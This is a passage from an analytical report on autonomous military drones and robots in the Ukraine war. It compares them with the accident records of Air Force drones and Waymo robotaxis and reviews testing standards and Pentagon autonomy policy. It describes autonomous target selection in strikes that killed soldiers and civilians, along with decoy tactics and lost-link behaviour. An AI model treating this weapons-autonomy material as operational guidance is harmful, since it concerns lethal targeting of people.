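Groups of drones could save more labour, but there is little evidence from combat. Bondar found only small-scale experiments by March 2025. Firstpost's *In a first, Ukraine's 3 AI drones decide when and how* later summarised a Wall Street Journal report in which three Ukrainian drones flew to a Russian position at night and coordinated the timing of their strike. These drones were a swarm because they adjusted to one another, but the strike doesn't show that swarming reduces the number of operators, since one person can sometimes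 manage three drones that don't coordinate.

### When the software picks the target

A few reported attacks went beyond terminal guidance.

| Attack | What the software reportedly did | Reported result |
|---|---|---|
| Near Chasiv Yar, mid-2024 | Ten Ukrainian drones cut their links and attacked whatever targets they found in a set area | "A couple" of Russian soldiers dead |
| Occupied Crimea, over several months | Ukrainian drones chose fuel depots and military equipment | No civilian casualties, according to Ukraine |
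| Zaporizhzhia, 6 July 2026 | A Russian drone chose its final target at a petrol station | Hit a nearby building; three civilians dead |

The claim about Chasiv Yar comes from Alexander Kokhanovskyy, who runs a Ukrainian drone company. Ukraine hasn't confirmed it, and Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) points out that an attack without a link leaves no video or operator's log to check. InternetUA reports that piloted drones found the bodies afterwards. Kokhanovskyy's side inferred that the autonomous drones had killed the soldiers, but something else could have. The test, with ten drones and two deaths, is also too small to show whether the software did better or worse than pilots would have.

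Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used 10 AI-controlled Terminator drones to kill Russian soldiers* reports that one academic concluded the test must have shown the military value of keeping humans involved. That may be right, since Kokhanovskyy described the test as a one-off. But Ukraine's ban on fully autonomous final targeting of people would be reason enough not to repeat it. Officials were discussing looser rules with manufacturers in 2026.

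The evidence from Crimea is a statement by Fedorov, the former defence minister, which La Nación's *Rusia prueba en Ucrania drones con IA* repeats from The New York Times. Fuel depots are large and don't move, so they are among the easiest targets to recognise. No civilian deaths were reported, which is encouraging, but putting a useful upper limit on the risk would require knowing the number of flights.

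Zaporizhzhia is the best-documented case. The drone that killed the three civilians was one of about six that flew together without sending radio signals, according to Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of the New York Times investigation. The drones can't have coordinated by radio, so each was probably running its own copy of the same program rather than acting as part of a swarm. Wreckage from these attacks contained cameras and small commercial computers but no antennas for remote control.

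A drone without an antenna could be following a fixed route to fixed coordinates, so the missing antenna doesn't prove that software chose the target. Rzeczpospolita's *Rosja testuje nową broń AI. Są pierwsze ofiary* makes this point and reports stronger evidence from Ukrainian specialists, who read the drone's unencrypted computer and found terrain images and code for recognising objects such as propane tanks. The specialists belong to one side in the war, but journalists saw two of the captured drones, and Nvidia confirmed that the computer in the photographs was its product.

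The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* reports that the drone failed to get round a building beside a petrol station. Operators had sent it to that station, apparently to find the propane tanks. A Ukrainian drone expert described the system as trained in virtual reality, so it may have failed because a real street differed from the simulation. But a building next to a petrol station is an ordinary obstacle, and human pilots hit walls too. People had also chosen to send an explosive drone to a civilian site, and even more people might have died if the software had worked.

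It is less clear what the Hornet does. *Ukraine using AI-powered drones to strike Russian targets deep behind front lines* (Teslova, 2026) quotes Nick Brown of Janes, a defence intelligence company, as saying that Ukraine can launch hundreds towards a rough area more than 100 miles away and use AI to direct them onto military targets as they find them. Zhluktenko describes a Hornet linked to its operator through Starlink. Both accounts can be right if the software finds the targets and a person approves the attack. Some drones may also allow either method. LB.ua reports that the Khartiia Brigade's AI drone, Bumblebee, can work with or without a pilot, so inspecting one wouldn't show how soldiers used it on a given day.

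### Puddles, decoys and plastic sheeting

Heorhii Volkov, who commands a drone unit in that brigade, told CEPA that AI targeting often fails in cluttered surroundings. Trees interfere with it, and it sometimes mistakes the glint of a puddle for a vehicle, so operators have to check each automatic lock. His criticism is more believable than a seller's praise because his unit relies on these drones and says they give it an advantage.

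Both armies also try to deceive each other by setting up dummy artillery and camouflaging real guns. Bondar writes that such tricks confuse both software and people, but also that good software can spot decoys that fool the human eye. Whether software spots a particular decoy depends on the data it was trained on. Engineers respond by retraining it on recent combat footage, and the enemy then tries new tricks.

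In Zaporizhzhia, people have surrounded gas tanks at petrol stations with plastic sheeting set at different angles to mislead drones' cameras, according to Yeniçağ's *Savaş alanında korkutan milat*. The sheeting is cheap, but it would be useless against a pilot who knew where the tanks were. It's too early to say whether it works against the drones' software.

Russia has also moved some drones from onboard guidance towards remote control. Its long-range Shahed drones used to fly mainly to fixed coordinates, without a pilot. Business Insider's *Russia Turning More Shaheds Into Operator-Guided Drones, Hunt Targets* (2026) reports that Russia is now fitting some with radios that relay signals between drones, so that a pilot can steer them around interceptors and towards new targets. A pilot is worth adding when the target moves or the defender reacts, as long as the drone has a radio link, so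 the trend in war is not simply from remote control to autonomy.

Remotely controlled drones have also failed when conditions changed. The American company Skydio designed its X2 drone to US military requirements from the early 2010s, when troops in Iraq and Afghanistan faced little jamming. The drone used fixed frequencies, and in Ukraine in 2022 Russian jamming cut its links and shortened its range, which damaged the company's reputation. Skydio's staff then made more than 30 visits to Ukraine and built a successor that resists jamming and can navigate without GPS. Critics of autonomy describe the same pattern of failure and correction in autonomous systems, but the X2 depended on a control link. Skydio told Bondar that its team had foreseen the weakness and warned of it.

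Another American drone seems to have avoided early failure. Shield AI's V-BAT, a reconnaissance aircraft, first flew against seven jammers at a Ukrainian test range. It then flew 95 kilometres into contested territory and found a Russian air-defence battery, which Ukrainian rockets struck. This is the manufacturer's account of a single mission, but it suggests that developers can learn from harsh trials some of what they would otherwise learn by losing machines in combat.

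### Will operators stay?

Goncharuk, who runs a company that develops autonomous navigation, argues that jamming and the shortage of pilots make autonomy indispensable. He points out that basic training for a new pilot takes at least three months, and that a remotely driven evacuation robot can stop under fire with a wounded soldier aboard if its link fails. Recent events give his argument some support. Euronews' *Ukraine improves jet-powered drone interception rates, but Starlink disruptions threaten progress* (2026) reported that Ukraine was shooting down more of Russia's jet-powered drones by late October 2026, but that disruptions to Starlink threatened that progress.

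Azhnyuk defines true autonomy as carrying out a whole mission without human instructions or outside data, but his examples require much less. Target lock already cuts training for one of the hardest parts of the job to a day or less. A robot that could retrace its route to where the signal was good might save a wounded soldier without being able to plan a mission. The shortage of pilots remains the better argument for more autonomy. Azhnyuk hopes that full autonomy could multiply Ukraine's FPV force by a hundred, but he told the Kyiv Independent that mass deployment was nowhere in sight.

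Others expect operators to remain. One expert quoted in UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication* warns that an error during a 200-kilometre flight could turn a drone against friendly troops or civilians. An uncorrected heading error of one degree would put it 3.5 kilometres off course by the end. Map matching can fix that, but the drone can still attack the wrong target when it arrives. Bondar said in 2025 that Ukrainian software could tell a tank from a person, but not a Russian soldier from a Ukrainian one, or a soldier from a civilian. More capable AI may do better, but without a communications link it has to fit on the drone's own computer.

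Irina Terekh, who heads the Ukrainian weapons maker Fire Point, also thinks a person should make the final decision, even though the company uses map matching to correct the end of the flight. Terekh has no obvious commercial reason to play down a feature of the company's products. In Latvia, Origin Robotics went further with its Blaze interceptor, which finds and follows its target with AI but destroys itself if it loses its link. Losing a drone each time this happens is reasonable over a friendly city, but not at a heavily jammed front.

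Much of the disagreement stems from differences in how long a drone flies after a person last sees the target. With target lock, that is often less than a minute, and little can change. On a 200-kilometre flight at 200 km/h, it could be an hour, by which time a column of military trucks may have gone and buses may be using the road. A supply robot on a known route can also operate for an hour without human control, but its mistakes are less likely to kill anyone. Mykyta Rozhkov of Frontline Robotics, a Ukrainian manufacturer, predicted in the summer of 2026 that robots would carry out "practically autonomous" operations in real combat within 12 months, UNIAN reports. If he is right, such operations are more likely to start with supply runs than with long-range attacks on moving targets.

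## Accident records of military drones and driverless cars

How soon robots can work "practically autonomously" in combat depends partly on how quickly they become reliable in daily use. Two of the longest public accident records come from the US Air Force's large drones and Waymo's driverless taxis. People fly most of the drones by remote control, while the taxis drive themselves, so comparing the records helps show whether early failures happen only in autonomous machines.

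### Predator, Reaper and Global Hawk

The Predator and its larger successor, the Reaper, are armed drones with a pilot on the ground. The Global Hawk is a high-altitude reconnaissance aircraft that flies planned routes largely by itself while an operator supervises. The earliest rates in the table come from Hal Hornburg, an American general, who gave them at a conference in the early 2000s. The others come from Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Remotely Piloted Aircraft, Safer Every Day* and from three Air Force Times articles, *Number of Air Force drone-related mishaps has remained steady since 2011* (2018), *Deadly aircraft accidents declined in 2021, Air Force says* (2022) and *Air Force's costliest accidents, maintainer injuries rose in 2023* (2024).

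| Aircraft | Year | Serious accidents per 100,000 flight hours |
|---|---|---|
| Predator | Early 2000s | 32.8, then 49.6 a year later |
| Global Hawk | Early 2000s | 167.7 |
| All three drones | 2011 | 3.8 |
| All Air Force drones | 2016 | 3.58 |
| Reaper | 2017 | 1.4 |
| All Air Force drones | 2023 | 2.91 |
| Crewed Air Force aircraft | 2021 | 0.94 |

Lemondronor's *UAV safety trends* (2012) cites a 2003 congressional report that put the accident rate of drones at 100 times that of crewed aircraft. But new aircraft crash often, with or without a pilot aboard, and they have flown so little that a few crashes produce an enormous rate. Three crashes in 1,800 flight hours would be enough to produce the Global Hawk's figure. It is fairer to compare aircraft at the same total number of hours flown. On that basis, Lemondronor reports, the three drones it examines had accident rates very close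 to those of the F-16 and F-22 fighters.

Nearly all the improvement came in the first decade, and the levelling off since then is roughly what Duane's growth curve predicts. The 2011 rate is based on 13 accidents, which could easily have come from a true rate anywhere between 2.0 and 6.5, so the lower rate for 2023 may be due to chance. The Reaper's excellent 2017 rate is based on only four accidents.

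Many of the failures had nothing to do with remote control. A 2003 Pentagon reliability study attributed well over half of American drone failures to engines and flight controls, about a sixth to human error and about a tenth to communications. Even perfect onboard autonomy would have prevented little more than a quarter of them. Eng
ines still fail, and in May 2023 a Reaper's engine failed over Africa and the pilot had to ditch the aircraft in the ocean, at a cost of more than $21 million, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine.

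*Remotely Piloted Aircraft*, from the Air Force training magazine *Torch*, credits the Predator's improvement to better pilot training and changes to the airframe. The Reaper and Global Hawk also had backup systems similar to those in crewed aircraft. Part of the fall in the accident rate came from replacing one aircraft with another, which complicates the claim that reliability grows through use. If Predators had six accidents per 100,000 hours and Reapers two, a fleet's accident rate would fall from 5.6 to 2.4 as it went from 90% Predators to 90% Reapers, even if neither aircraft became safer. This still counts as learning if the Reaper's designers drew on Predator crashes, but it takes years and a new aircraft. The Predator itself also improved, to about 6.6 accidents per 100,000 hours at one point, a steeper decline than the F-16's, according to *Air & Space Forces Magazine*.

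The way the Air Force counts accidents also makes the later years look safer. In fiscal 2010 it raised the damage threshold for a "Class A" accident, its most serious category, from $1 million to $2 million, so some accidents dropped out of the statistics. Longer flights can also lower the accident rate per hour. If one flight in 5,000 crashes on take-off or landing, ten-hour flights have two such crashes per 100,000 hours and twenty-hour flights have one. Between 2007 and 2011 the Predator's annual flying hours tripled to 239,000, but the published figures don't show how much of the increase came from longer flights. Accident statistics leave out aircraft that an enemy shoots down, as Yemen's Houthis have done to several Reapers.

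### Early ground robots

Ground robots were much less reliable at first. *Follow-up analysis of mobile robot failures* (Carlson, Murphy and Nelson, 2004) cites studies in which robots for rescue and military work ran for 6 to 20 hours between failures. *How UGVs physically fail in the field* (Carlson and Murphy, 2005) draws on ten studies of 15 models, including the search of the World Trade Center ruins and two years of regular use of 13 robots.

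Those 13 robots failed every eight hours on average and were available less than half the time, which implies that a typical repair took more than eight hours. The robot's body caused 42% of the failures and its control system 29%. These numbers can't be compared with the Air Force's, because they include any fault that stopped a robot from working normally, even if it was cheap to fix.

A robot that fails once every eight hours on average has a 92% chance of completing a 40-minute supply run without failing, but only a 22% chance on a trip as long as the 12-hour rescue near Pokrovsk.

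A 30-pound US Army robot for detecting chemical and biological weapons had an 80% failure rate in trials, according to *Ground Drones Falling Apart* (2003). Cold and rain stopped it, vibration was "deadly", and its batteries needed changing every hour and a half. Armed forces have published few comparable figures since. Long missions in Ukraine suggest that robots now last longer, but news reports of successful rescues can't show how much longer.

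### Waymo on city streets

Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, has by far the largest record of autonomous operation around the public. Its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. Waymo compares the crashes it must report to federal regulators with police records of human drivers in the same counties, giving more weight to the areas where its taxis drive most. Its cars had 82% fewer crashes with an injury, at 0.67 per million miles against 3.77 for human drivers. Over the full distance, that is about 182 crashes, compared with 1,023 at the human rate. For crashes with a serious injury or a death, the numbers are about three and 58.

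Waymo did this analysis itself. People don't report every crash to the police, so the company raised the figure for human drivers, assuming that 32% of injury crashes go unreported. Without that adjustment, the reduction would be smaller but still large, at 74%.

Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026) summarises an independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety. The study found that Waymo's cars had 68% fewer crashes serious enough to report to the police than human drivers did, over about 50 million miles in four cities from 2021 to 2024. In Austin, however, Waymo's cars had a higher crash rate than human drivers. Waymo's own figures now show 84% fewer injury crashes there. The two studies count different crashes, and Waymo had probably driven few miles in Austin by the end of 2024, so the difference may reflect growing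 reliability in a new city or just a small sample.

Waymo's advantage hasn't grown steadily. It reported 85% fewer injury crashes in 2023, according to The Verge Today, and 73% fewer at about 22 million miles, according to Highways News' *Waymo publishes data suggesting its robotaxis are almost four times safer*. The company reported 82% fewer at both 170 million and 271 million miles.

Waymo's changes in method, its move into new cities, and crashes beyond its software's control could all hide an improvement. Nearly half of its injury crashes were front-to-rear collisions, for which its rate is only 48% lower than human drivers'. Better software in a taxi can do little to stop another driver from running into the back of it.

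The flat record also suggests that much of the learning happened before the public began riding. Google started the project in 2009 and spent years testing with people behind the wheel. Waymo is therefore evidence that an autonomous machine's first deployment can go well, at least when its makers have a decade to prepare. Waymo says it hasn't yet driven far enough for a meaningful comparison of deaths, as Kalra and Paddock's estimate would suggest.

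### Freeways

The 82% covers ordinary streets only. In November 2025 Waymo started offering driverless rides on freeways, which its co-chief executive Dmitri Dolgov called "very easy to learn but very hard to master". Baron's *In US first, pioneering robotaxi company Waymo will take to freeways* reports that a Waymo engineering director also warned that construction and police activity could be different there. Waymo had therefore already identified the area where its cars would later fail.

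On 11 April 2026 one car in Phoenix drove past ramp-closure signs and into a construction zone, and on 19 April five more did the same. On 18 May seven cars near San Francisco drove between cones into active work lanes. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), a filing with the US road safety regulator, gives two causes. The software sometimes failed to recognise the construction zone, and sometimes gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards on the freeway. Engineers could easily foresee construction zones, but they might not have foreseen that a rule meant to keep the car safe from other hazards would send it into one. Perrow's theory of accidents is about interactions of this kind.

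Twelve of those 13 cars made the mistake on two days. Each car ran the same program, so a closure that led one car to make the mistake was likely to do the same to the next. Human drivers make this mistake too, but it would be unusual for seven of them to make it in one day.

Waymo restricted freeway driving, recalled 3,871 cars, updated their software and began returning to freeways on 25 June. Between 1 October and 6 November another eight cars entered closed lanes. Tiền Phong's *Taxi không người lái lại mắc 2 lỗi an toàn lớn* reports that Waymo then further restricted where its cars could go, and that three more entered a coned-off area on 9 November.

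Two days later California banned driverless Waymo cars from its freeways, calling the cars an "imminent hazard to public safety". The state cited three cars that had entered a closure on 5 November and one that tried the next day to get past highway patrol vehicles holding back traffic. Waymo also stopped its driverless freeway rides in every other market (Kelety, 2026, *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*). None of the closed-lane incidents that autumn caused a collision or an injury.

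There were 13 incidents in 38 days in the spring and 11 in 40 days in the autumn. Without knowing how many freeway miles the cars drove in each period, outsiders can't tell whether the rate per mile fell. But the June update didn't solve the problem, and The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports that Waymo was still working on a remedy on 20 November.

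### Floods, police officers and school buses

Waymo's other recalls show that a car can detect a hazard correctly and still respond wrongly. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the software could detect water too deep to cross on faster roads and slow down without stopping. On 20 April, an empty taxi drove onto a flooded road in San Antonio and was swept into a creek, where crews recovered it four days later. Another empty car had got stuck in high water there 16 days earlier, according to WSOC-TV's *Waymo recalls 3,800 robotaxis after glitch caused vehicles to enter flooded roads* (2026). A supply robot with the same fault would drive into a flooded crater even after detecting the water.

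In May a Waymo taxi stopped correctly for a police officer directing traffic by hand. Passing cars then hid the officer from view. When the junction cleared, the taxi set off without permission and hit another vehicle. The software had recognised the instruction but stopped following it once it could no longer detect the officer. Waymo has linked no other collision to this fault, and finished updating its cars on 6 November.

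Each new software version can break something that used to work, as the school-bus fault in Waymo's cars shows. American drivers must stop for a school bus that is letting children on or off. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) traces the fault to software released from August 2025, which let a car stop for a bus and then move off too early. The school district in Austin listed 19 violations, at least five of them after Waymo said it had fixed the fault, according to BGR's *Waymo Issued A Huge Safety Recall On Its Self-Driving Cars*. In November 2026 regulators began to examine whether the remedy had worked.

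### Advice from a distance

People also help Waymo's cars, in a form of supervised autonomy. When a car's software is uncertain about a situation, it sends a request to a remote assistance worker, who looks at the scene and answers a question, often multiple-choice. The car can use or reject the answer, and its own software steers and brakes throughout. Waymo (2024) compares this to phoning a friend. The workers don't watch cars continuously, and a delay of 150 to 250 milliseconds each way matters less than it would for someone steering.

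On 17 February 2026, about 70 of these workers were on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, according to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026). That is one worker for every 43 cars, the latest ratio the company has published. Some of the cars are parked or charging, so the ratio doesn't measure fan-out. It doesn't show that requests are rare either. The fleet drove about four million miles a week, or 340 miles for each hour a worker was on duty. If a request took one minute, the staff could have answered one every 5.7 miles. The real frequency may be far lower, but *Remote Back Seat Operators*, from the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, reports that all seven companies the senator questioned refused to disclose it.

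Koopman argues in *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers* that a car can be "in charge" while a person still does part of the driving. This objection is reasonable when a remote worker's answer decides what the car does next. Federal investigators found that one Waymo passed a school bus that had its stop sign out after a remote worker gave the car incorrect information. The car's ability to reject bad advice didn't prevent the error, and relying on a person added another possible source of failure.

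A large disturbance can overload the remote staff who assist driverless cars. When a power cut knocked out traffic lights across San Francisco in December 2025, many Waymo cars stopped in the road. Waymo said its cars had sent requests for confirmation at the dark junctions faster than its staff could answer them.

Driverless cars also need more staff in unfamiliar places. The Chinese company WeRide had one operator for every 40 cars in 2025, compared with one for every ten a year earlier, but in Saudi Arabia it had one for every three, according to Elektroniktidningen's *40 robotaxi per operatör på Weride* (2026). Some of that difference may come from local rules or the small size of a new fleet.

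### From mapped streets to a shelled road

Military drones and driverless taxis both became much safer than their worst early versions, either before or during public use, and then improved more slowly. Waymo's cars have also performed well on city streets while repeatedly having trouble on freeways and in floods. Military robots should follow these patterns, though they probably won't improve at the same speed.

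Waymo's cars drive on roads the company has mapped in advance (Quartz, 2026), and many of the construction zones they entered were planned closures. On a supply route under fire, craters and wrecks appear without notice. Waymo also repeats its trips on a scale no army can match. If Ukraine's 100,000 ground-robot missions averaged 20 kilometres each, they would total 1.2 million miles, which Waymo's fleet covers in a little over two days. Ukraine's miles are also spread over many robot models, and software lessons from one model don't automatically help another.

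Failures of military robots are also harder to learn from. Waymo usually gets the car back with its recordings, and regulators can demand an explanation. A robot that burns out on a forest track may leave only a frozen picture on its operator's screen, and its crew may never find out whether a mine, a drone or its own software stopped it.

A driverless taxi that loses contact with its remote staff can normally pull over and wait. Stopping is the safest fallback in a city, and Waymo's good record depends partly on having that option. On an exposed road, stopping is often too dangerous for a military robot, so its software would have to keep driving in the same situations where a Waymo car gets help from staff.

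Deliberate attack makes the largest difference. The Air Force compiled its drones' record mostly in skies where the enemy could do little against them. Waymo has faced some mild sabotage. In 2023 activists in San Francisco found they could immobilise a driverless car by putting a traffic cone on its bonnet. Waymo's engineers can study a fault like that while most of the public leaves the cars alone, but an enemy would exploit it at once.

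## Rules and methods for finding and correcting failures

A trick like the traffic cone works until engineers correct the software, so the damage depends on how quickly they find the fault, fix it and check the fix. Civilian and military engineers do this in much the same order.

### From a list of hazards to a wider release

Engineers begin by defining the conditions of use. For a supply robot, these might be unpaved tracks with slopes under 20 degrees, water no deeper than 30 centimetres and temperatures above −10°C. Next they go through each function and ask what would happen if it failed, acted late or acted when it shouldn't. The US military's safety standard, MIL-STD-882E, ranks most hazards by severity and probability. Nobody can reliably estimate the probability of a bug that hasn't appeared yet, so for software the standard uses the program's degree of control instead of probability.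 A program that brakes by itself needs stricter testing than one that only displays a warning.

After simulation, the robot goes through supervised trials, in which a person follows it with a stop button. Each press counts as a failure that would have happened without that person. A few robots then start real work on one route while engineers log every fault, correct it and test again. The engineers also have to repeat the old tests, because a fix can break something that used to work, as happened with Waymo's cars and school buses. They should widen the conditions only after that, preferably one at a time. If robots first face snow, darkness and jamming in the same week and start to fail, it is hard to tell which change was responsible.

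Updates also go out in stages. Suppose an update for 1,000 robots has a fault that locks the brakes at the first frost. If only 50 robots have the update when the frost comes, the army loses the use of 50 robots instead of all 1,000. Rarer faults take longer to find. A fault that disables 1% of updated robots a day has a 39% chance of showing up among those 50 on the first day and a 95% chance of showing up within six days.

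### Known and unknown hazards

ISO 21448 (2022), an international safety standard for road vehicles, covers harm that can occur when nothing has broken. For example, a camera may work as designed while the software fails to recognise a flooded crater. The standard sorts driving scenarios into four groups, shown here with examples for a supply robot.

| | Safe | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| **Known** | A dry track the robot has crossed in tests | A flooded crater that engineers have listed but the software handles badly |
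| **Unknown** | A gravel bank nobody tested, which the robot would cross easily | A pattern of shadows nobody has thought of, which the software takes for a wall |

Engineers deal with known hazards by changing the robot or by forbidding its use in the conditions that cause them. They look for unknown hazards by driving varied routes, simulating unusual combinations of conditions and studying near misses. A successful search lengthens the list of known hazards, so a robot with a long list may be safer than one whose makers hardly looked.

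Under the standard, makers must argue that the remaining risk is acceptable and keep monitoring the vehicle after release, but they don't have to prove that no unknown hazards remain. The Good–Turing estimate is one way to quantify part of the remaining risk.

ISO 21448 does not cover cyberattacks or deliberate abuse of a vehicle, which limits its use in war. A track that a robot has driven 500 times counts as a known safe scenario, but an enemy can make it unsafe by placing something beside it that confuses the cameras. The standard's four groups of scenarios still help engineers organise their work, but an army has to keep rechecking the scenarios it has classed as safe.

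### The limit on repeated repairs

Under the Pentagon's handbook on reliability growth, MIL-HDBK-189C (2011), managers draw a planned curve for the failure rate before testing starts and set aside periods for repairs between rounds of tests. If the failure rate is higher than planned, they can add repair time or change the design before the army has bought thousands of machines.

The handbook separates failure modes that engineers will fix from those they will tolerate, for example because a repair would cost too much. It also assumes that a fix usually removes only part of a problem. Together, these set a ceiling on what repeated testing and repair can achieve:

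longest average time between failures = starting time / (1 − share addressed × effectiveness of fixes)

Suppose a robot initially fails every 10 hours on average. If engineers address the failure modes that cause 90% of its failures, and each fix prevents 80% of the failures it targets, the average time between failures can't rise above 10 / (1 − 0.9 × 0.8), or about 36 hours. An army that needs 50 hours would need better fixes or a better initial design, because testing the same design for longer won't raise that limit. Duane's growth curve has no such limit, so it can overstate what a long programme of trial and error will achieve.

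### Directive 3000.09

Pentagon policy makes much of this practice mandatory for weapons. The Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (January 2023), requires enough testing to give confidence that a weapon will work in realistic conditions "against adaptive adversaries". For autonomous weapons that need senior approval, developers must also show before fielding that they can reprogram the weapon fast enough to correct unintended behaviour that testing missed.

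After the first operational tests, every further change must be checked to ensure it hasn't weakened critical safety features. If an update creates a new operating state, such as searching without a link, the Pentagon's testing office can order separate tests of that state. A change in how the weapon switches between states may require new operational tests of the whole system. Programmes must also watch for changes in the weapon's surroundings that require more testing.

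A substantially different algorithm, environment, set of targets or expected countermeasure can also require a new review by three senior officials. The deputy defence secretary can waive that review in urgent cases, but the waiver doesn't cover the directive's separate section on testing. How often reviews are needed depends on what counts as "substantially" different, since officials would be reviewing the same drone every few weeks if every new enemy tactic counted.

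The directive has a large gap. It doesn't cover unarmed platforms, such as a supply robot that drives itself, or munitions that an operator guides by hand, which probably include many attack drones on fibre-optic cables. Other Pentagon rules cover the testing of such equipment, but the directive's special attention to adaptive enemies applies only to weapons with some autonomy. Russian jamming cut the links to Skydio's X2 drone in 2022, which suggests that remotely controlled machines need the same attention.

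The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (5 June 2026) ordered an update within 90 days, by early September, and a review every year after that. IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* reports that the new text had not come out by late September.

The memorandum distinguishes reliability, which means working without failure "under given conditions", from robustness, which includes performing outside the intended conditions. A robot could be highly reliable on farm tracks without being robust. The memorandum also requires AI systems to be controllable, which it defines as the ability to monitor them and take corrective action. A one-way drone without a communications link can hardly meet that definition in flight, though its makers may be able to correct later drones.

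CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the revised directive should also cover the software that assigns targets to many weapons at once. This would help with common-cause failure, because each drone could pass its own tests while a shared program running elsewhere sent all of them to the wrong place.

International rules are less likely to fill the gaps. IANS, citing The Washington Post, reports that in September 2026 American and Russian diplomats removed from a United Nations draft a requirement that autonomous weapons operate in a "predictable" and "reliable" manner. The final text also dropped references to traceability, which would help investigators find out why a weapon failed.

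### Pressure to approve faster

Written requirements don't guarantee that anyone looks for faults, and an army that doesn't monitor its machines will learn about rare faults mainly from accidents. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes a survey by the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress. The office asked ten officials about ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. Six said their teams had identified risks in using the project in operations, and three didn't know whether anybody would monitor it continuously after deployment. Some of the projects were at an early stage, and the Pentagon's guidelines were a memo rather than binding rules.

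The Pentagon is trying to approve equipment faster. In September 2026, Hegseth signed a memo on counter-drone systems that allows interim approvals when tests point to a low or manageable risk (ExecutiveGov, *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*). Commanders must weigh the risk of delay as well as the risk of use. The armed services may not repeat a safety review for the same system and use unless a material change creates a new risk. Hegseth issued a corrected copy of the memo in November (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*).

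Counting delay as a risk is reasonable. Suppose an enemy uses a trick that destroys 2% of a fleet of 1,000 robots each day, and an update defeats the trick but has the fault that disables 1% of updated robots a day. If the army tries the update on 50 robots for six days, it loses about 110 machines, nearly all of them among the 950 still waiting. If it updates every robot at once, it loses about 60. With the frost fault, though, the immediate update could disable all 1,000. The best choice depends on whether the update could bring a fault that disables the whole fleet at once, and engineers don't know that yet.

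AI can write fixes faster than people, but the fixes still need to be checked. MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development* describes Pentagon rules that took effect in September 2026. They treat AI-written code as unverified and require a person to approve AI-generated changes to safety-critical functions. Developers must also record the models, versions and important datasets they used, which makes faults easier to trace. Under these rules, testing and approving a fix will probably take longer than programming it.

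### When the link drops

Lost-link behaviour is one of the most important functions to test, because it takes over when the operator can't help. The table compares the main options.

| Behaviour | Where it works well | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| Stop and wait | A city street, or a position under cover | The robot is an easy target and may block the route |
| Return to good signal or to base | A route that was safe on the way out | The enemy may be waiting there, or may follow the robot to its crew |
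| Circle | A drone or boat waiting out a short loss of signal | It uses up fuel or battery and stays in view |
| Continue | A supply run, or an attack on a fixed target | The orders may be out of date |
| Abort by landing, crashing in an empty area or self-destructing | An armed drone near people | The army may lose a machine each time |

On a shelled road, a robot that always stops when jammed lets the enemy choose where it stops. A jammer aimed at the most exposed stretch would strand one vehicle after another there. A robot that always returns along the same track is almost as predictable.

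A robot's response to a lost link can depend on how long the link has been gone. Of the 19 times operators lost control of the Uran-9 in Syria, 17 lasted no more than a minute. If a stationary robot has a 2% chance of being hit each minute, its chance of being hit rises to 84% over 90 minutes. It could therefore wait briefly, then back up to where it last had a good signal. If that didn't restore the link, it could continue or go home. This takes little intelligence, but the robot does need to determine where it is and whether it can drive to its destination.

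Lost-link behaviour can also fail. In August 2010, a US Navy Fire Scout helicopter drone lost its link over Maryland. It should have flown back to its airfield, but it entered restricted airspace near Washington before operators regained control. The Navy blamed a software problem. Normal use rarely tests a function that runs only in emergencies, so testers have to cut the link on purpose, in many places and at difficult moments.

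Armed robots have fewer acceptable options when they lose their link. The 2012 directive had a specific rule for lost communications, but the 2023 text relies on general ones. A weapon that started choosing its own targets when its link dropped would count as autonomous and would usually need senior approval. A weapon that can't complete an attack within the time and area its commander intended must end the attack or get more input from the operator. Without a link it can't get that input, so it must end the attack.

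Commanders face a similar problem with people who are out of contact. Many Western armies use mission command, in which a leader explains the purpose of an operation and how much risk is acceptable, and subordinates decide the details. Hepworth and colleagues examine how far the principles of mission command can apply to machines. An officer could at least choose, before each trip, what a supply robot will do if it loses its link. If the robot is taking batteries to a position under attack, it may be justified in continuing on old orders. If it is carrying a wounded soldier, it might head for the nearest cover instead.

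### Retraining between attacks

Ukraine has shortened the time it takes to correct failures by letting private companies train AI on military data. According to Breaking Defense's *Trained on classified battlefield data, AI multiplies effectiveness of Ukraine’s drones*, which is based on Bondar's research, military drones supply some of the data, and volunteers collect and label much of the rest, including pictures of Russian vehicles from social media. The volunteers must follow government labeling standards. The data goes into Delta, a battlefield information system that volunteers developed and the government runs.

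A company can then assemble a dataset for its own needs and train a model on it, but both the data and the training stay on government computers. Only the finished guidance program leaves those computers, and it is encrypted so that Russian engineers can't easily copy it from a captured drone. Most of these programs began as free, publicly available models. They are small, which makes them cheaper to train and easier to update.

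Developers often tailor training data to one sector of the front, one type of drone and even one camera. A high-flying reconnaissance drone photographs a truck from a different angle than a low-flying attack drone, so its pictures may be of little use for training the attack drone. Pal and colleagues distinguish between familiar and unfamiliar conditions, and tailoring the data makes more of a drone's work familiar.

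A narrowly tailored model can become outdated when its unit moves. A drone trained for a static sector full of trenches may meet fast-moving infantry a week later, which puts the same software in a novel environment. Tailoring also requires more testing. For example, three sectors, four types of drone and two cameras make 24 versions, each of which could respond differently to the same update. However, a single mistake is less likely to disable all 24.

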